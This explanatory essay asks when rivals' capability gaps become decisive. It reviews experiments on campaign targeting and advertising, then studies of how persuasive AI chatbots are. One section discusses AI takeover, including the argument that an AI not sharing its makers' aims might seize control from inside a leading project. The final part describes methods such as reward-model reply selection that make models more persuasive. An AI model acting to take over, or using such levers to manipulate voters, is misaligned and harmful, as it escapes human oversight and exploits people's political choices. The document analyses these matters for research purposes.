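# When Capability Gaps Between Rivals Become Decisive Advantages

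## What a decisive advantage is and what campaign analytics does

A capability gap is a difference in how well rivals' tools, data or skills perform the same task. For example, one retailer may forecast demand better than another, or one candidate may know more than an opponent about which voters are worth visiting. People often explain a victory by pointing to such a gap, but it is usually hard to tell whether they are right because nobody can rerun the contest with equal tools. Election campaigns allow a better test than most contests do. They recur and end on a fixed date with a counted result, and for more than two decades political scientists and campaign staff have run randomised experiments on the letters, calls, visits and adverts through which any data advantage must take effect.

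The results of those experiments do not fit well with what commentators have said about particular elections. The effects that researchers measure are mostly small. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) puts a persuasion effect (the change in candidate preference that a message causes) of 2 percentage points at the high end of what expensive campaigns achieve. Yet MIT Technology Review's *Obama's Data Techniques Will Rule Future Elections* (2012) profiled the big-data techniques that, in its words, "gave" Barack Obama a second term as US president. The Swiss publication Das Magazin credited Donald Trump's 2016 victory to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that advised his campaign, and BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About* described how that article spread. According to Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data*,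 Obama's own data staff would freely admit that number-crunching had not won the election. The New Statesman (2020) judged that the evidence on Cambridge Analytica's supposed decisive effect had mostly gone against it.

### Better tools, winning and staying ahead

Some of this disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that a side has better tools, that it wins because of them, and that it keeps winning after its rivals respond.

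Evidence of a capability gap is the easiest kind to find. In 2012, Obama's opponent, Mitt Romney, had his own media-buying system, Centraforce, which used some of the same data as Obama's. Yet Romney's analysts told MIT Technology Review that they never worked out what Obama's advertising buyers were trying to do. Their account is evidence of a capability gap, but it doesn't establish why Romney lost.

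A capability gap is a decisive advantage if the contest would have had a different winner without it. Campbell (2001) applied the same standard to whole campaigns in *When Have Presidential Campaigns Decided Election Outcomes?*, counting a campaign as decisive only if it reversed the popular-vote result that would have occurred without it. He compared polls from just after the party conventions with the eventual vote in the 14 presidential elections from 1948 to 2000, and checked whether late deciders had overturned the verdict of early deciders. Campaigns typically shifted the vote by about 4 points, but they probably reversed the outcome only in 1948 and 1960, with 1976, 1980 and 2000 as possible further cases. Except for Thomas Dewey in 1948, every candidate who led by 54 to 46 or better after the conventions won.

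So whether a tool is decisive depends as much on the margin as on the tool's effect. Obama led Romney for almost the entire race, as The Intercept (2015) pointed out, and data could have helped him without being responsible for his win. In a very close election, almost anything can be decisive. John F. Kennedy beat Richard Nixon in 1960 by 0.2 percent of the popular vote, according to the JFK Library's *A Tale of Two Campaigns*. A debate, a speech and a mailing could each have been necessary for Kennedy to finish ahead of Nixon, and there would be no more reason to call one of them the cause than the others. Campbell thinks the 1960 campaign probably decided the result, but he counts everything that happened between the conventions and election day as part of the "campaign", including economic news and foreign crises, so his finding does not single out any one tool.

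Nickerson and Rogers note that the value of analytics looks quite different depending on whether it is compared with no targeting or with the rules of thumb that campaigns used before. To judge whether an advantage is decisive, a campaign's analytics should be compared with its rival's. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimated that presidential campaigning in the aggregate brings millions of people to the polls who would otherwise stay at home. But if both sides have the same means of producing this effect, there is no gap between them, and the effect may favour neither.

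A durable advantage is one that persists after rivals have had time to copy it or respond. Nickerson and Rogers describe the American parties as in an "arms race" over data, and report that most of the techniques in use were taught in standard undergraduate statistics courses. An advantage built on such techniques could decide one election but disappear by the next.

### What a campaign does with its data

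Campaign analytics is the use of voter data, statistical models and experiments to decide whom to contact, how and with what message. Its main product is a list of people to contact.

Campaign analytics starts with the voter file, a list election authorities compile of everyone registered to vote in a state or district. O'Reilly's *Data and Democracy* describes a typical file as holding contact details, basic demographics, a record of which elections each person voted in and, in most states, a party affiliation. It doesn't show how people voted, which is secret. Analysts then add census averages for the neighbourhood, past results for the precinct (the smallest voting district) and the campaign's own records, such as who has donated, volunteered or opened its emails. Campaigns also buy commercial data, but less than their reputation suggests. Nickerson and Rogers found that the most important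 purchase tends to be up-to-date phone numbers. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases is expensive, covers few people, and adds almost nothing once the model includes a person's past behaviour.

The analysts use this material to calculate scores for each voter. A turnout score is the estimated probability that the voter will vote. Campaigns used to rely on a crude version, calling someone a "2 of 4 voter" if they had voted in two of the last four general elections. A model that uses a voter's whole record, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in who turns out.

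A support score, usually from 0 to 100, estimates how likely a voter is to prefer the candidate. The campaign asks a sample of voters directly and uses their answers to build a model that estimates scores for everyone else. A score of 50 means that about fifty of every hundred voters with the same profile would back the candidate. Any one of them might feel strongly, so the score doesn't mean that a voter is undecided. In large groups the scores can be very accurate. Before the polls opened in Ohio in 2012, Obama's analysts sorted the 103,508 early voters of Hamilton County by support score and predicted 56.4 per cent for him; he got 56.6. This is good evidence that the campaign knew its voters, but it doesn't show that the campaign had changed any of their minds.

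To predict how voters will respond to a message, analysts need a responsiveness score, called a persuadability score when the aim is to change a voter's choice. They cannot get one from records alone, so they run a randomised message test. The campaign picks voters at random, sends a message to some of them and nothing to the rest, then polls both groups. Because chance alone decided who got the message, the difference between the groups estimates its average effect. The analysts then look for kinds of voter among whom the difference was larger, and use the pattern to score everyone in the voter file. This last step is less reliable than the experiment because voters' traits are not assigned at random. If women responded more than men, the reason may be something other than sex that differs between the two groups. A campaign can test persuasion in the summer and use the results in the autumn,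 but most turnout experiments yield results only after election day, in time for the next race.

The campaign then chooses whom to contact. Suppose the file contains a voter named Ellen Marsh, who is 52 and lives in an evenly split suburb. She votes for president but skips most other elections. Her turnout score this year is 60 and her support score is 85. She probably agrees with the campaign but may well stay at home, so a volunteer visits her in the last week. If their conversation raises her chance of voting by 2 percentage points, 85 per cent of that gain goes to the candidate and 15 per cent to the opponent, for a net gain of 0.014 of a vote. The campaign needs about seventy such conversations to gain one net vote. Canvassers manage two to four an hour, so that vote takes between 18 and 36 hours of canvassing.

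If Marsh had instead voted in every election for twenty years and had a support score of 50, urging her to vote would be a waste, and the campaign would use her persuadability score to decide whether to try to win her over. If people like her moved towards the candidate in the message test, the campaign would put her on the list for adverts. If they moved away, as sometimes happens in such experiments, it would leave her alone. It would also leave her alone if her turnout score were 4, because changing the mind of someone who never votes gains nothing. If she scored 98 on both turnout and support, she would need neither a reminder nor an argument, though the campaign might ask her for money.

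Campaigns used to find it nearly impossible to aim television adverts at particular voters, because audience data covered little besides age and sex. In 2012 the Obama campaign gave a list of persuadable voters to Rentrak, a research firm, which looked for them in cable companies' billing files and supplied their viewing histories under anonymous household numbers. Software that the staff called the Optimizer divided the day into 96 quarter-hours and calculated which slots across 60 channels reached the most persuadable viewers per dollar. MIT Technology Review reported that, as a result, the campaign advertised a lot on marginal stations and at odd hours.

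The value of campaign analytics depends on how many people a campaign can afford to reach. Nickerson and Rogers consider a hypothetical electorate of 8.5 million and a message with an average effect of 2 points. They suppose that the message has three times the average effect on the most responsive fifth of voters, twice the average on the next fifth, the average effect on the third, none on the fourth, and a negative effect on the last. A campaign that can contact only a fifth of the electorate gains 34,000 votes by choosing people at random and 102,000 by using the scores, three times as many. A campaign that can contact four-fifths gains 136,000 at random and 204,000 with the scores, only 50% more. The poorer campaign therefore has more to gain in relative terms, but it is also less able to pay for analysts.

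The arithmetic of turnout works differently, because a careless campaign brings out its opponent's voters as well as its own. In a precinct with N registered voters, let s be the share who support the candidate, e the error rate of the support scores and β the turnout effect, meaning the change in the share of people who vote that the contact causes. The net gain from contacting everyone whom the scores mark as a supporter is

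βN[s(1 − e) − (1 − s)e].

Nickerson and Rogers assume an error rate of 15 per cent in evenly split places, which makes this 0.35βN. They compare it with an older method, in which canvassers identify the preferences of half the voters and then sweep through friendly neighbourhoods, skipping known opponents. The same formulas give 0.25βN for that method. In a precinct of 1,000 voters with a turnout effect of 1 percentage point, the scores produce 3.5 net votes and the sweep 2.5. The difference is largest in evenly split precincts and shrinks towards zero where nearly everyone votes the same way. Analytics can make outreach more efficient, but if the visits and calls do not raise turnout, β is zero and neither method produces any net votes.

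### The claim that analytics wins elections

The claim is older than any of these techniques. In 1959 Ed Greenfield, a political consultant who had worked for the losing Democratic candidate in 1956, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to help the party win in 1960. His scientists, led by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, used old opinion surveys and election returns to sort voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", and issues into 52 clusters. They could then use a computer to predict how each type would respond if the candidate took a given position. Before the computer had advised anybody, the founders were already arguing that a small gain in the right state could matter more than larger losses elsewhere. Jill Lepore, the company's historian, quotes their pitch in *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, on the history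 site Bunk. A strong civil rights speech in the South might lose 2 to 3 per cent in states that the Democrats would carry anyway and gain half a per cent in a crucial northern one.

Simulmatics told the Kennedy campaign to take a strong line on civil rights and to confront the issue of his Catholicism openly, and Kennedy did both. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) recounts that when the public learned of the company's "People Machine" simulation after the election, many people thought it an unfair and even sinister advantage. Digital Trends' *The birth of big data* quotes a 1961 Harper's Magazine article by Thomas Morgan, the company's own publicist, who wrote that nobody knew what influence, if any, the simulation had had, and that at most it may have encouraged strategists who already agreed with it. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970.

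Campaigns made little use of such methods for decades afterwards. Computing was expensive, and until 2002 no federal law required states to keep electronic records of who had voted. Nickerson and Rogers think people were the larger obstacle, because consultants got work through their social networks, and few of them or the candidates who hired them thought statistically. After George W. Bush won re-election in 2004, Republican strategists got credit for microtargeting, or choosing messages for individuals or small groups from data about them. In Ohio that year, groups allied with the Democrats were still concentrating on likely Democrats, with little regard for whether those people would vote anyway.

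By 2008 the same network of groups was targeting supporters who might not turn out and regular voters in the middle. Obama's campaign that year gathered 13 million email addresses, against 3 million for John Kerry's in 2004, and tested its online fundraising appeals on random groups of users. His 2012 campaign had an analytics department, which journalists described as the secret of his re-election. After 2016, Cambridge Analytica was credited with, or blamed for, Donald Trump's victory. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an undercover reporter that "we did all the research, all the data, all the analytics, all the targeting", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *'We designed Trump campaign strategy'* (2018). The firm's selling point was adverts tailored to each voter's personality. According to *Psychographics*, a commentary from the business school IMD, there was no evidence that Hillary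 Clinton's campaign could do the same.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. This is a far higher bar than a decisive advantage in the ordinary sense, since a company could win a market with the best AI model and be nowhere near world domination. The advantage needed also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A later version of the entry adds that domination may require being safe from future attacks as well as present ones, which would make durability part of the definition.

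Strategists care about this because, if one AI project could get that far ahead, much would depend on who ran it and whether they controlled their AI. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered two possibilities. An AI that did not share its makers' aims might take over the world from inside the leading project, or a project that did control its AI might use its lead for something more limited, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. He was answering people who thought such a lead very unlikely because they expected progress to spread across many projects through trade and theft, the runners-up to be only slightly behind, and coalitions to form against whoever was in front. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more, even if AI progress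 were gradual, and described his case as an argument by analogy.

A campaign scholar would recognise this dispute over how large a lead is, how large it must be to change the outcome, and how fast others catch up. The historical cases are just as hard to interpret. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants argued about the atomic bomb. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of most of its industry and would not have collapsed over a few more cities. The American lead was about as wide as a capability gap can be and lasted four years, but people still disagree about whether it was decisive.

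An important difference between elections and these contests is that the losing party keeps its donors and voters, can hire people who worked for the winner, and gets another try on a date known in advance. People who worry about AI fear a contest with no next round. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) frames the economic version of this worry as a question of when an early lead becomes durable dominance rather than a temporary gain.

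A capability gap leads to lasting dominance only if several questions are resolved in the leader's favor. Campaign research provides a good deal of evidence on the earlier questions. The evidence on the later ones is thinner, and more of it consists of economic models, historical cases and argument.

1. Does the tool move anything that matters? An accurate forecast of how people will vote is worth little if no message changes what they do.
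2. Is the movement enough to change the winner? This depends on how close the contest is and on what the rival's own tools are doing at the same time.
3. Can rivals respond in time, by copying the tool, buying it, stealing it or finding some way around it?
4. Does the lead grow? Some leads shrink as others learn from them, while others might help their holder to improve faster than anyone else.
5. Can the winner lock it in, using the position it has gained to stop rivals from contesting it later?

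## How many votes targeting and advertising move

When a campaign chooses its contacts well, its effect on votes is hard to measure. Suppose volunteers visit 10,000 people with high support scores, and 70 per cent of them go on to vote for the candidate, against 45 per cent of the people nobody visited. Most, and perhaps all, of that 25-point difference existed before the visits, because the campaign picked people who already leaned its way. Advertising raises a similar problem. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* that campaigns tend to buy adverts in competitive districts, so comparing places with many adverts and places with few partly means comparing close races with safe ones.

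Random assignment, which campaigns use in message tests, avoids this problem. On average, the people who get the letter or visit start out similar to those who don't, even in ways that voter files don't record.

Researchers mainly run survey experiments and field experiments. In a survey experiment, people watch an advert online and answer questions straight afterwards. This is cheap and precise, but it tends to overstate the effect, because people who see an advert at home can look away and have weeks to forget it. In a field experiment, a real campaign delivers the message as it normally would and researchers measure the result later. They can check turnout records to see whether each person voted, but the ballot is secret, so to study vote choice they must either ask people or randomise whole neighbourhoods and compare the counted votes.

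### Persuasion close to a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online adverts in American elections. They used each study's average effect on all the voters the campaign tried to persuade, not on subgroups that researchers picked out after seeing the results. Contact in the last two months of a general election had an average persuasive effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

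Eight earlier studies of personal contact near election day, through canvassing and phone calls, found an average effect of -2 points, but the standard error was 1.7 points, so the true effect could have been a useful gain or a serious loss. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a large American labour federation. Working America recruited voters by mail into an online opinion survey that had no visible link to the campaign, then sent canvassers to visit those who enrolled. Some of the people who answered the door heard the case for a candidate, and the others heard an unrelated placebo message. Comparing these two groups kept the many people who were out from diluting the result.

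In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was about a quarter of a percentage point against the canvassers' candidate, with a standard error of about 1 point. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain this, because the same organisation had moved support by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and its visits in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly 2 points, more than canvassing usually does.

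Campaigns do seem to change minds earlier in the year. Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which researchers had measured the effect of an early contact twice. In three of them, they could also check whether the same kind of contact worked late in the race. The effects below are in percentage points, and only those in the first column differ reliably from zero.

| Contest and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
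|---|---|---|---|
| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 | -0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television adverts | 5.4 | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| US Senate in Ohio, canvassing | 5.9 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| State legislature in Washington, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

If a campaign tested a message in the summer and found a large effect on opinion the next day, that effect would probably be gone by November, and repeating the message in October would not bring it back. A campaign that relied on the next-day result would therefore overestimate how much the message would affect the election.

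Kalla and Broockman's explanation for this is that, close to a general election, voters already know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments they are likely to remember, so a leaflet adds little. If this is right, persuasion should be easier where voters can't choose by party label, and the evidence mostly fits. The average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns and 4.5 points in primaries, although the primary studies were so few and noisy that the confidence interval runs from -1.4 to 10.4.

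### Finding the voters who respond

These averages are for lists that campaigns drew up with ordinary methods. A campaign that knew exactly who would respond might do much better, and the same research includes some evidence that this is possible.

In Oregon in 2008, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights and wanted to unseat a Republican senator. The group surveyed voters, then sent a mailing only to those who had said they were pro-choice, many of whom did not realise that the senator was not pro-choice. The mailing moved these recipients' vote by 3.9 points. The conditions were favourable, because the senator held a position unpopular in his state on an issue voters easily understand, and the group knew each recipient's opinion. Most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign usually cannot learn each voter's opinion.

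In a second case, in North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that the flyer won over Black voters and put off white ones, which the organisation had not expected. It took many white voters off its list, and a later measurement suggested that the new list was more likely to produce a gain overall.

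Working America did something similar more widely that year, running early experiments and then sending its canvassers to the types of voters who had responded. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a brief for practitioners by Kalla and Broockman, reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. In a US Senate race in another state, the experiment-guided targeting yielded 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. Both numbers are large compared with an average of zero. The first is also the right comparison for judging a capability gap, because a rival without experiments would still have polls and intuition.

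The evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for the zero effect. Once the organisation had chosen its best targets, it wanted to visit all of them, so there was no random control group. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in opinion among people who got a visit with the change among people who did not. This works only if opinion in the two groups would have changed equally without the visits. The academic article gives four such estimates, for the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina. Only the estimate for the presidential race in Ohio, 2.75 points, differs reliably from zero. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so this adds about 5.5 votes to the margin per 100 conversations, close to the figure in the brief. The four estimates average 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. Kalla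 and Broockman warn that the exceptions could be statistical flukes.

Even if the gain is real, a campaign needs a lot of labour to achieve it. At 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, gaining a thousand votes takes almost 18,000 conversations. Canvassers manage two to four an hour, so that is between 4,500 and 9,000 hours of work, on top of the cost of the early experiments.

The voter data also limits what targeting can do. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh argued that campaigns see voters mainly through public records and know much less about individuals than their reputation suggests. What they know depends heavily on what each state records. The change of targets in North Carolina was possible because the state's voter file lists race, which many states' files do not. Even a well-funded operation can lack basic facts. In the digital advertising experiment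 by Aggarwal and colleagues, party registration was missing for 72 per cent of the two million participants, so the researchers relied on modelled support scores. Facebook reported that it could match only 60 per cent of the people on the advertiser's list to accounts, and some of those matches were probably wrong.

### Whole advertising programmes

Many campaign professionals object that field experiments test too little advertising. One pollster compared them to feeding somebody a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. A voter in a contested state may see hundreds of adverts, and the effect of one more may be a poor guide to the effect of all of them.

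The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues answers this objection. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The adverts ran in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Acronym aimed them at people with middling support scores who paid little attention to politics or were less likely to have a degree, and it kept a random control group out of the programme. The analysis covers 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group. The people Facebook could match saw an average of 754 adverts each, at a cost of $4.46 per person.

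The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout (-0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2) among people whose scores leaned towards Biden. It fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among those who leaned towards Trump, a fall that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups, 0.7 points, is just statistically significant. Even if all the extra voters among the Biden leaners chose Biden, he would have gained four votes per thousand people in that group.

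The experiment measured only whether people voted, though some press reports took these figures for changes in how they voted. The adverts were meant to change minds and may have done so among people who were going to vote anyway, but turnout records don't show whom people voted for. The analysis also leaves out everyone over 55, because Acronym lost part of the record of whom it had assigned to see the adverts. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five details, such as the month in which Acronym spent most on persuasion (February, not July), and none of the corrections affects any conclusion.

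*Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment that randomised Facebook and Instagram adverts across 210 postal districts in Florida before the 2018 congressional elections and compared the official results. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was -0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85. The adverts cost only $60,000, and the experiment was too small to detect a 1-point gain reliably. Combining it with three earlier field experiments on digital adverts gave an estimate of 0.7 points, give or take 0.4. None of the four had found a statistically significant effect by itself.

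In 2020 academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took the opposite approach and removed all political adverts from randomly chosen users' feeds for the six weeks before the presidential election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*). The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week. Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or donations.

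For a separate group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only the adverts that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of names or records of who had visited their websites. This is a close test of what campaign data adds on social media. In that group, the vote appeared to shift towards Trump by 2.7 votes per 100 people, which would mean that the targeted adverts had been helping Biden. But the result was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they had examined. Removing all the adverts also produced no such shift, and the apparent effect was concentrated among people who would have seen few adverts anyway. Allcott and colleagues think it was probably a chance result.

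The lack of effects may be partly because most of the adverts were not designed to persuade. By one classification, 46 per cent of the presidential adverts people saw asked for donations and only 26 per cent were meant to persuade. Both parties showed their adverts mainly to their own supporters. Undecided voters, whom popular accounts portray as the victims of targeting, saw fewer political adverts than voters who had made up their minds.

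Although the experiment detected no effect, the adverts may still have won enough votes to be worth the money. Social media adverts are cheap, so a campaign can profit from effects much too small for an experiment to find. The Facebook results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, but earlier research had put television at about 6 votes per $1,000, well below that limit.

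### Choosing the message

Better tools can also help a campaign choose what to say. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses data from every relevant test that Democratic and allied campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests adverts on online panels, so no campaign could have hidden its failures. The data cover 146 survey experiments on 617 video adverts, with more than 500,000 respondents.

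The average advert moved vote choice, measured straight after viewing, by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020 and 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. After removing the noise in each test, the researchers estimated that the adverts' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018 (the article's text says 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects), 0.5 points in the less prominent 2020 races and 0.3 points in the presidential race. Each standard deviation is very roughly half the average effect, so adverts 50% more persuasive than average are quite common.

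Campaigns cannot easily predict which adverts will succeed. Research assistants coded the videos for tone, speaker, emotion, use of facts, production quality and other features that consultants and academics think matter. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently from one set of races to the next. A campaign with an experienced media consultant may therefore do no better than one without, unless it also tests its adverts.

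Testing helps a campaign choose its most persuasive advert. Suppose a campaign makes ten adverts whose true effects follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation half the size of the mean. The best of the ten will, on average, be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign that could measure the adverts perfectly and ran only the best would therefore get about 77 per cent more persuasion than an average advert would give for the same airtime. Real tests are noisy, so the actual gain would be smaller, and each extra advert costs money to make.

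Hewitt and colleagues simulated the trade-off between spending on testing adverts and spending on airing them in a typical US Senate race. They assumed that an advert costs $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per respondent to test, and that every $200 spent airing untested adverts on television gains one net vote. The best plan was to spend between 10 and 13 per cent of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million then gained 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 that untested adverts would have gained. A campaign with $5 million gained 15,197 on top of 25,000. The richer campaign gained almost ten times as many extra votes from testing because it could afford to test more adverts and then show the best one to more people.

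Voter-targeting scores help a poorly funded campaign more, in relative terms, than a rich one, while good adverts help most when a campaign can show them to everybody.

Adverts have far smaller effects in the field than in surveys, by a factor of about 100 on the researchers' own conversion. The simulation assumes that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion, so that the best advert in the survey is also the best on election day. Nobody has tested this assumption. Some adverts might make a strong first impression that fades, while others make a weaker one that lasts. If so, a campaign that picks the winner of an online test could be picking the wrong advert.

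*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested what microtargeting adds over showing everyone the single best message. The messages were about policies, not candidates. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the study randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups. The first was a control group. The second saw messages that a model had picked to suit traits such as age, gender and party. The third saw messages drawn at random from the same set, and everyone in the fourth saw the message that had done best in earlier tests.

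On immigration, the targeted messages persuaded more people than either alternative. But their advantage varied widely between the study's two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a different campaign situation. MIT News reported that matching messages to several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than matching them to one. David Rand, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," by which he meant targeting on many traits at once. Targeting on a single trait did help. In these experiments, a firm with thousands of facts about each voter would have had no advantage over a campaign that knew only the most useful one.

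### Does a small average mean that analytics does not matter?

It is tempting to go straight from small average effects to the conclusion that analytics cannot win elections. One problem with this is that the value of analytics lies in a difference between two averages. Suppose a campaign makes n contacts. Let τ₀ be the average gain in net votes per contact on its old list and τ₁ the average on a list drawn up with better tools. The better tools are worth

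n(τ₁ − τ₀).

An experiment on the old list estimates τ₀, but τ₁ may be nonzero even if τ₀ is zero. For example, a message might gain 4 net votes per 100 contacts in one half of the electorate and lose 4 per 100 in the other half. A test on the whole electorate would then show no average effect. If the campaign can assign three-quarters of voters to the correct half and contacts only those it marks as responsive, it gains 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 net votes per 100 contacts. The North Carolina flyer may have been such a case.

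The size of the gain depends on how much voters differ in their responses and how well a campaign can predict those differences. Kalla and Broockman found no type of voter who was reliably more persuadable across their experiments. Independents were no easier to move than partisans, though they did respond somewhat more in the Swayable surveys. Campaigns that have found responsive voters have done so by running new experiments in the race at hand, which were expensive and whose findings may have been useless two years later.

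The average effect of advertising does matter, however, when campaigns choose between adverts. If every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the field, testing multiplies whatever effect the advertising already has. A 60 per cent improvement is valuable if television advertising gains a vote for every $200 spent, but worth very little if adverts change hardly any votes. The $200 figure comes from non-experimental research, and field experiments on television advertising are still scarce. Kalla and Broockman guess that television adverts also have close to zero effect in general elections, but say they have less evidence for this than for mail or canvassing.

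Most field experiments also measure one contact at a time. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign. The studies of Acronym's programme and of Facebook's adverts make very large cumulative effects from social media unlikely, but they do not rule out gains that would matter in a close race.

Turnout is another reason not to judge analytics as a whole by the persuasion results. Canvassing brings people to the polls, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that Working America's canvassers would have produced more net votes in 2016 by mobilising supporters than by trying to persuade. Support scores are useful for identifying those supporters.

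Finally, these experiments hold the rival's campaign fixed. The opponent doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so its adverts reach treated and untreated voters alike. The average effect was still about zero, which rules out one old explanation for small effects, that each side's messages work but the other side's replies cancel them.

Kalla and Broockman argue that late messages fail partly because voters have already heard both sides. If so, the experiments measure what a campaign gains from one more contact when both sides are active, not what it would lose by going silent while its opponent continued. They also do not capture how the opponent might respond to a successful tactic.

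For the same reason, the 15,197 votes in the Senate simulation are what a campaign gains from testing if its opponent changes nothing. An opponent with the same budget and equally good tests would gain about as many, and the two gains would cancel. Swayable worked on the Democratic side in every US Senate race that forecasters rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. It also worked in 20 per cent of toss-up House races in 2018 and 56 per cent in 2022, and it says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the great majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025. Other firms sell the same service. The archive contains no Republican adverts, so it cannot show how much of the benefit remained after Republicans did their own testing.

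## How much AI adds to political persuasion

Canvassing is slow and, close to a general election, changes few people's choice of candidate. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. It might make each conversation more persuasive or cheaper, or just let a campaign talk to more people. Whether this gives one campaign an advantage over another depends mostly on how much more persuasive the best models are than cheaper ones that any rival can get.

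### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants needed only two turns to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

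In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what raised the effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points on the 100-point scale) |
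|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than one might expect. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version, at 11.8 points, was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The two GPT-4o versions differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from the bulk of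 its text.

To test post-training, the researchers built a reward model, an AI system that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, and trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The method worked best on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It raised the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. This is the best evidence that a group with little money could match a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. But the small model's result depended on a large model, because the reward model was a modified GPT-4o, and the conversations used to train it cost money to collect.

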